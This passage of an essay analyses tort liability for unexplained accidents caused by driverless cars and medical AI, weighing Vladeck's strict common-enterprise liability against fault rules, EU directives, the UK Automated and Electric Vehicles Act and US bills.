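Liability for every crash has the effect that Abbott fears. Payouts rise from 40 to 60 even though automation prevents 40 crashes. A buyer who pays for that liability, through insurance or the price of the car, would have a reason to keep driving themselves.

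Vladeck's rule would not make automated cars cost as much in payouts as human drivers. It raises the manufacturers' bill by a quarter, from 12 payouts to 15, which is still well below the human drivers' 40. With 12 crashes due to defects, the costs would be equal only if another 28 crashes were unexplained. That would be nearly half of all driverless crashes, and so many unexplained crashes would be a more urgent objection to driverless cars than the cost of the rule.

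The objection still has some force. A human driver would not pay for a blameless accident, so the three extra payouts make the automated car slightly less attractive. The number of payouts could also grow if courts called accidents unexplained too readily, since some of the 45 crashes with outside causes will have messy evidence. The example also leaves out legal fees, which could favour either side.

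Abbott's premise that product liability is strict is also questionable, because design claims resemble negligence claims. Casey calls "strict" product liability a "zombie regime" for this reason. If Casey is right, rather similar rules already apply to human drivers and automated cars in most of the accidents that matter.

Another way to remove the bias against machines is to be stricter with human drivers. If they had to pay for every crash, they would pay for 100, compared with 60 for automated cars, and the safer option would be cheaper again. Abbott's later standard for human drivers moves in this direction. A lenient rule for machines, by contrast, leaves some victims to bear the cost of a technology that benefits everyone else. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, describes lenient negligence rules of this kind as a subsidy for activities that judges favour.

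### Does liability discourage innovation?

The best-known evidence that liability can chill innovation comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied what followed a wave of patient lawsuits around 1990 over jaw and silicone breast implants. Some implant makers went bankrupt, so the plaintiffs turned to the large companies that had supplied the raw materials. DuPont, for example, had sold about five cents' worth of Teflon for each jaw implant. It won most of its cases, but defending them was very expensive, and big suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

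Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after this shock. If both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends, the difference between them measures the effect of the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. Patents for the materials did not fall significantly, presumably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business.

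This is good evidence that liability can stop useful work, including work by firms that weren't sued. But it doesn't show that strict liability is worse than a fault-based rule. DuPont mostly won under the existing rules, and its industry withdrew anyway. Patents are also an imperfect measure of useful inventions, and liability can encourage invention too. In an earlier study, Galasso and Luo found that laws limiting doctors' liability were associated with fewer new medical devices, perhaps because doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy safer equipment.

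The implant case partly supports Vladeck's argument about predictability. A supplier can add a known annual liability to its prices, but one facing hundreds of unpredictable lawsuits over a five-cent part may sensibly leave the market.

Vladeck's own rule, however, would not be very predictable, because someone has to look for a human error before a court can call an accident unexplained. The manufacturer and the victim could skip that search by agreeing that the manufacturer will pay, but they can already do that by settling. A broader rule, such as liability for every crash that the automated car causes, would be easier to predict but more open to Abbott's objection.

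### Different rules for different harms

Courts may not have to choose one rule for all AI systems. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey agree with Casey that the opacity of AI is less of an obstacle than many scholars think. Many legal tests depend on outcomes and on whether the defendant acted reasonably, so a court can apply them without knowing how the system reached its decision. In 2019, Abraham and Robert Rabin had taken the opposite view for highly automated vehicles. They proposed replacing fault-based law for these vehicles because they expected disputes about algorithms to overwhelm it, and Casey directed his main criticism at them.

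Abraham and Sharkey think the harder question is whether the law should be uniform. Over several centuries, American and English injury law moved from many special rules towards one general standard of care. Abraham and Sharkey would reverse some of that shift for AI. They think it would fail more often than not to treat every AI system as a product, to treat every one as a service, or to give all of them the kind of immunity that online platforms have for users' posts. They would use negligence, product liability, strict liability or legislation, depending on the setting.

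Like Abraham and Sharkey, Vladeck wanted more than one rule. He would choose between rules based on whether anyone can find the cause of an accident, which a company learns only after the accident has been investigated. Abraham and Sharkey base the choice on how the AI system is used and the type of harm, which a company can mostly know before it sells anything. If predictability is the reason for strict liability, their criteria are better.

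## Who pays: joint liability, insurance and legislation

Even under a narrow rule, a court that awards damages for an unexplained accident has to name someone to pay them. Vladeck mainly proposes that the firms that built the car pay jointly, under a variation on "common enterprise" liability. Two writers on medical AI have adopted this idea directly. Legislators have mostly chosen other methods, some of which are simpler ways to settle who pays.

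### Why the carmaker would otherwise pay alone

Someone injured by a faulty car normally sues the carmaker. If a supplier's part caused the accident, the carmaker can try to recover some or all of what it pays from the supplier. But it needs evidence that the part was at fault, and in an unexplained accident there is none. Courts also generally protect component makers that did not help design or make the finished product. The carmaker would therefore have to pay the whole judgment.

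Vladeck has two concerns about making the carmaker alone pay for such accidents. The sensors, computers and driving software may be the parts most prone to undetectable failure, and the carmaker may have bought them from other companies. Those companies would also have less reason to improve their products if they never shared the cost.

He isn't certain that the result would be wrong, since the carmaker sets the price of the car and can include an insurance premium in it. In a footnote he adds that computing keeps getting cheaper, so software will make up a shrinking share of the car's cost and the carmaker will be best placed to pay. This argument is weak, because a component's price is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

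### An idea from fraud cases

The Federal Trade Commission, Vladeck's former employer, often uses the common enterprise doctrine against related companies that defraud their customers. In *FTC v. Tax Club* (2014), a group of companies sold services to people who wanted to start small businesses, and customers complained of deceptive marketing. As Sundholm (2025) recounts, the companies objected that the complaint lumped them together without saying what each had done. The court replied that members of a common enterprise can be jointly and severally liable, meaning each can be made to pay the full amount. Courts look for signs of a common enterprise such as common control, shared offices and mingled funds.

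Vladeck would change the doctrine in two ways:

1. The companies would not have to operate jointly. It would be enough that they worked towards a common end, such as building a driverless car.
2. Nobody would have to have done anything wrong. In the fraud cases, the doctrine makes sure that every participant answers for a proven wrong. In Vladeck's version, the court would infer liability in order to protect the blameless victim.

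These changes remove most of the doctrine's original justification, which was that the companies had cheated someone and were separate mainly on paper, since they shared offices, officers and bank accounts. A carmaker and its radar supplier are usually independent businesses that have cheated nobody. Vladeck can take a name and a method of collecting money from the fraud cases, but he has to justify making these firms pay with his policy arguments about fairness and cost.

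Suppose a court awards Mrs. Arnold $900,000 against a carmaker, a sensor company and a software company. She can collect all of it from the carmaker, which can then ask the other two for their shares. If the software company is bankrupt, the other two companies have to cover its share, and she still gets the full amount.

Vladeck doesn't explain how to calculate the shares. Courts often divide damages according to fault, but here there is no fault to compare. If the shares were equal, a small sensor company would pay as much as the carmaker. Dividing damages according to what each firm earned from the car would be easier to defend, but under joint liability a small supplier could still owe the full judgment if the others couldn't pay. DuPont's experience with five cents' worth of Teflon suggests that some suppliers would rather leave the market.

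The arrangement would work as the court-ordered insurance that Vladeck wanted, because the firms could estimate the cost of such accidents and share it. He compares it to the American compensation program for children injured by vaccines, which is funded by a tax on vaccine sales. Vladeck's rule would require every victim to start by suing, whereas most cases in the vaccine program end without a lawsuit. A family that considers the program's offer inadequate can still sue the manufacturer.

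Vladeck's proposal is easily confused with industry-wide "enterprise liability", which applies when companies separately sell similar products and nobody can tell whose product did the harm. A federal court in New York used this theory in a 1972 case about children injured by blasting caps, and California's Supreme Court rejected it in 1980. Under Vladeck's rule, rival carmakers would owe Mrs. Arnold nothing, because she knows which car hit her. He would consider the industry-wide version only if there were few manufacturers and victims had trouble identifying the right one.

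### Doctors, hospitals and software companies

Chan's *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022) adopts Vladeck's idea most clearly. It proposes that physicians, hospitals and the manufacturers of clinical AI systems should form a common enterprise and be strictly liable for the harm these systems cause. At present, each of them may have a defence against an injured patient's claim. The physician can argue that nobody could have foreseen the system's mistake, the manufacturer can argue that it only had to warn the physician, and the hospital can argue that the physician was an independent contractor.

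Vladeck had in mind that the companies that build and maintain the machine would share liability. Chan's biggest change is to add the people and institutions that use it, partly because they benefit from it. This is convincing for hospitals, which can train staff on simulated cases and set up a way to report AI errors without punishing anyone, but less so for a physician who had no say in buying the system.

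Chan also examines an earlier scheme by Jessica Allain, in which a panel of experts would have to rule out a hardware failure before joint liability could apply. Chan objects that this first step could be slow and expensive and make compensation less certain. The objection applies even more strongly to Vladeck's rule, which requires someone to rule out every kind of human error.

Insurance also poses a practical problem. Chan notes that technology companies typically carry policies that cover financial losses but not bodily injury, and that few insurers were willing to extend them. Even if a court compels a company to act as an insurer, it can't compel an actual insurer to sell that company a policy.

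#### Sundholm's two changes

Sundholm also adapts Vladeck's theory to medicine, using the example of an imaginary eye-screening tool, DLeye, that keeps learning after hospitals adopt it. He raises two objections to joint liability.

One problem with joint liability is that powerful members of the group can push the cost onto weaker ones. A large health system could pay a patient and then recover the money by cutting clinicians' pay or demanding better terms from a small developer. Sundholm would therefore have courts require the group to divide the cost proportionally, possibly with advice from an expert panel. He admits that the panel's task would be extremely difficult, for the same reasons that finding fault is hard.

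The other objection is that liability without fault has no clear limit. Sundholm would make the group pay only when the tool falls below its own usual standard. In his example, DLeye detects disease 90% of the time, compared with 70% for competent clinicians. After its fifth update, it misses disease that all four earlier versions would have detected in the same image. A human would have missed it too, but Sundholm would still have the patient compensated because the tool has become worse.

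This standard is hard to apply. If a tool is right 90% of the time, a missed diagnosis may fall within its normal rate of error. An update may also improve the tool's average accuracy but cause a new mistake. Sundholm leans towards liability in that case, which moves him back towards Vladeck. He says he would ideally prefer Vladeck's stricter rule, and presents his own as a more achievable first step.

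#### One defendant, or none

Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, would start with a single defendant, the hospital. It would be broadly liable for negligent injuries within its system, provided it has the information needed to monitor the AI and adapt it to local conditions. If the developer keeps that information secret, liability would shift to the developer. Unlike joint liability, this rule gives developers a direct reason to share the information. But Sundholm doubts that hospitals have the expertise to use it.

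In *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* (2025), Sie objects to the whole approach. In his view, tort law exists so that people can hold someone accountable for wronging them. If nobody breached a duty to the patient, there is no tort, however serious the injury. Sie would compensate these patients from a no-fault fund modelled on the vaccine program.

This objection applies to the weakest point in Vladeck's argument, since he says himself that his common enterprise would contain no "wrongdoers". It matters less to anyone who thinks courts may also use tort law to spread losses, as they already do when they hold a blameless employer liable. Vladeck himself avoided a no-fault scheme for the practical reason that American states had tried no-fault car insurance to save on legal costs, and it had not worked as intended.

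Logue's *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* offers a better way to decide where strict liability belongs. He asks what kind of risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. An AI financial adviser fails this test because a market crash hurts all its customers at once, and the developer can neither prevent the crash nor insure against it. Unexplained car accidents pass more easily if they are rare and unrelated. If the same strange failure appeared in thousands of cars, it would be much harder to insure, but a court could infer a defect from a pattern like Toyota's.

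### The European Union

In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission rejected legal personhood for machines and proposed the closest European counterpart to Vladeck's common enterprise liability. It recommended that firms be jointly liable when they cooperate to supply parts of a "commercial and technological unit". To decide whether products form such a unit, a court would consider whether the firms marketed them together, how much the products depended on each other technically, and how specific their combination was.

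The group's example was a burglar alarm connected to a smart home system, with different companies supplying the alarm, the system, the installation and the software platform. The alarm fails to alert the police to a burglary. If the owner can show that some part of the unit failed in a way that makes someone liable, but not which part, all the companies are liable.

This resembles Vladeck's proposal but covers less. It helps victims who can't tell which firm is responsible, while Vladeck also wanted to help those who can't show that any firm is responsible. The resemblance isn't evidence of Vladeck's influence, because German law, for example, already made participants jointly liable when it was impossible to tell which of them had caused the harm.

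The European Parliament went further in October 2020, when it asked the Commission to propose strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. Operators could not avoid liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously. They would have to carry insurance, and their liability for death or injury would be capped at €2 million. Mrs. Arnold could have recovered under this rule without anyone having to classify her accident as unexplained, as long as the law listed driverless cars as high-risk. Parliament's draft resembles Vladeck's strict liability, but it holds the operator primarily liable rather than the makers.

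The Commission's milder AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk systems and allowed courts to presume a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI did. Victims would still have had to establish the fault, so the proposal would not have helped them when no one was at fault. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

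The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in 2024. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, which had long been in question. Two of its provisions bear directly on Vladeck's problem.

If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court must then presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive's preamble also comes close to rejecting the HAL argument, because it states that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm.

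Mrs. Arnold's chances would be better under this directive than under the American law that Vladeck described, but she could still lose. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, whereas Vladeck wanted it held liable even if there was compelling evidence against a defect. In many countries the manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, and that defence might succeed in exactly the cases Vladeck was worried about.

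The directive also allows joint liability, but only among firms that are each liable under its rules. A sensor company has to pay if its sensor was defective, but not merely because it helped build the car.

Some Europeans think this is not enough. In a 2025 study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini argued that a single operator should be strictly liable for high-risk AI. Like Vladeck, he favors liability without fault, but he opposes joint liability because a single defendant is easier for victims to find and its risk is easier for insurers to price.

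The directives and Parliament's draft do not cite Vladeck, but legislation rarely cites scholars, so their drafters may still have read him.

### The British insurer pays first

Under the United Kingdom's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself in Great Britain, its insurer pays the victim. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident, but not that it was defective or that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

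Unlike a victim under Vladeck's rule, a British victim doesn't have to wait for anyone to investigate the cause. The insurer and the manufacturer, who can both afford experts, can argue about the software later.

If nobody finds a cause, the insurer bears the loss and recovers it through premiums. Car owners therefore pay for unexplained accidents, as they would under the compulsory owners' insurance that Vladeck considered but did not favour. The act builds on the compulsory motor insurance that Britain has had since 1930.

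Mrs. Arnold would probably not receive full compensation, because the act reduces the payment when the victim's own carelessness contributed to the accident.

### Bills in the US Congress

American legislators have concentrated on the companies that develop AI. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs or inadequate warnings. The act would do little for a victim who couldn't identify a defect.

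The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026 that has not become law, is closer to his proposal. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The car that braked gently did something its designers had not intended, and Mrs. Arnold was a third party, so a rule like this could cover her if it applied to cars. Nobody would have to show that the accident was inexplicable. But the rule would concentrate liability on the developer, whereas Vladeck wanted to spread it among all the firms involved.

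### When companies own the cars

When Vladeck expressed doubts about making the owner pay, he assumed that the owner was an ordinary person who had bought a car. But in a footnote, he predicted that private ownership might become "a relic". Companies, cities or smaller communities would own fleets of driverless cars, and people would request them much as they already did taxis and Uber.

Private cars are still the norm, but driverless taxis have developed largely as Vladeck described. Cruise ran its robotaxis as a fleet, and Waymo, which grew out of the Google project he wrote about, does the same.

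A fleet company is a much better candidate for liability than a private owner. It decides where the cars drive, maintains them and keeps their data. It can also buy one policy for thousands of cars, or set money aside and insure itself. If it also wrote the driving software, it is both the owner and the main developer, so a rule that makes either one liable reaches the same company.

Joint liability still matters when several companies run the service. Waymo has used cars built by Jaguar, and in 2025 Uber began dispatching and maintaining Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta. Vladeck's common enterprise could include all three. But large companies like these can agree by contract in advance how to divide the cost of unexplained accidents, and a victim would need only a law requiring one of them to pay first.
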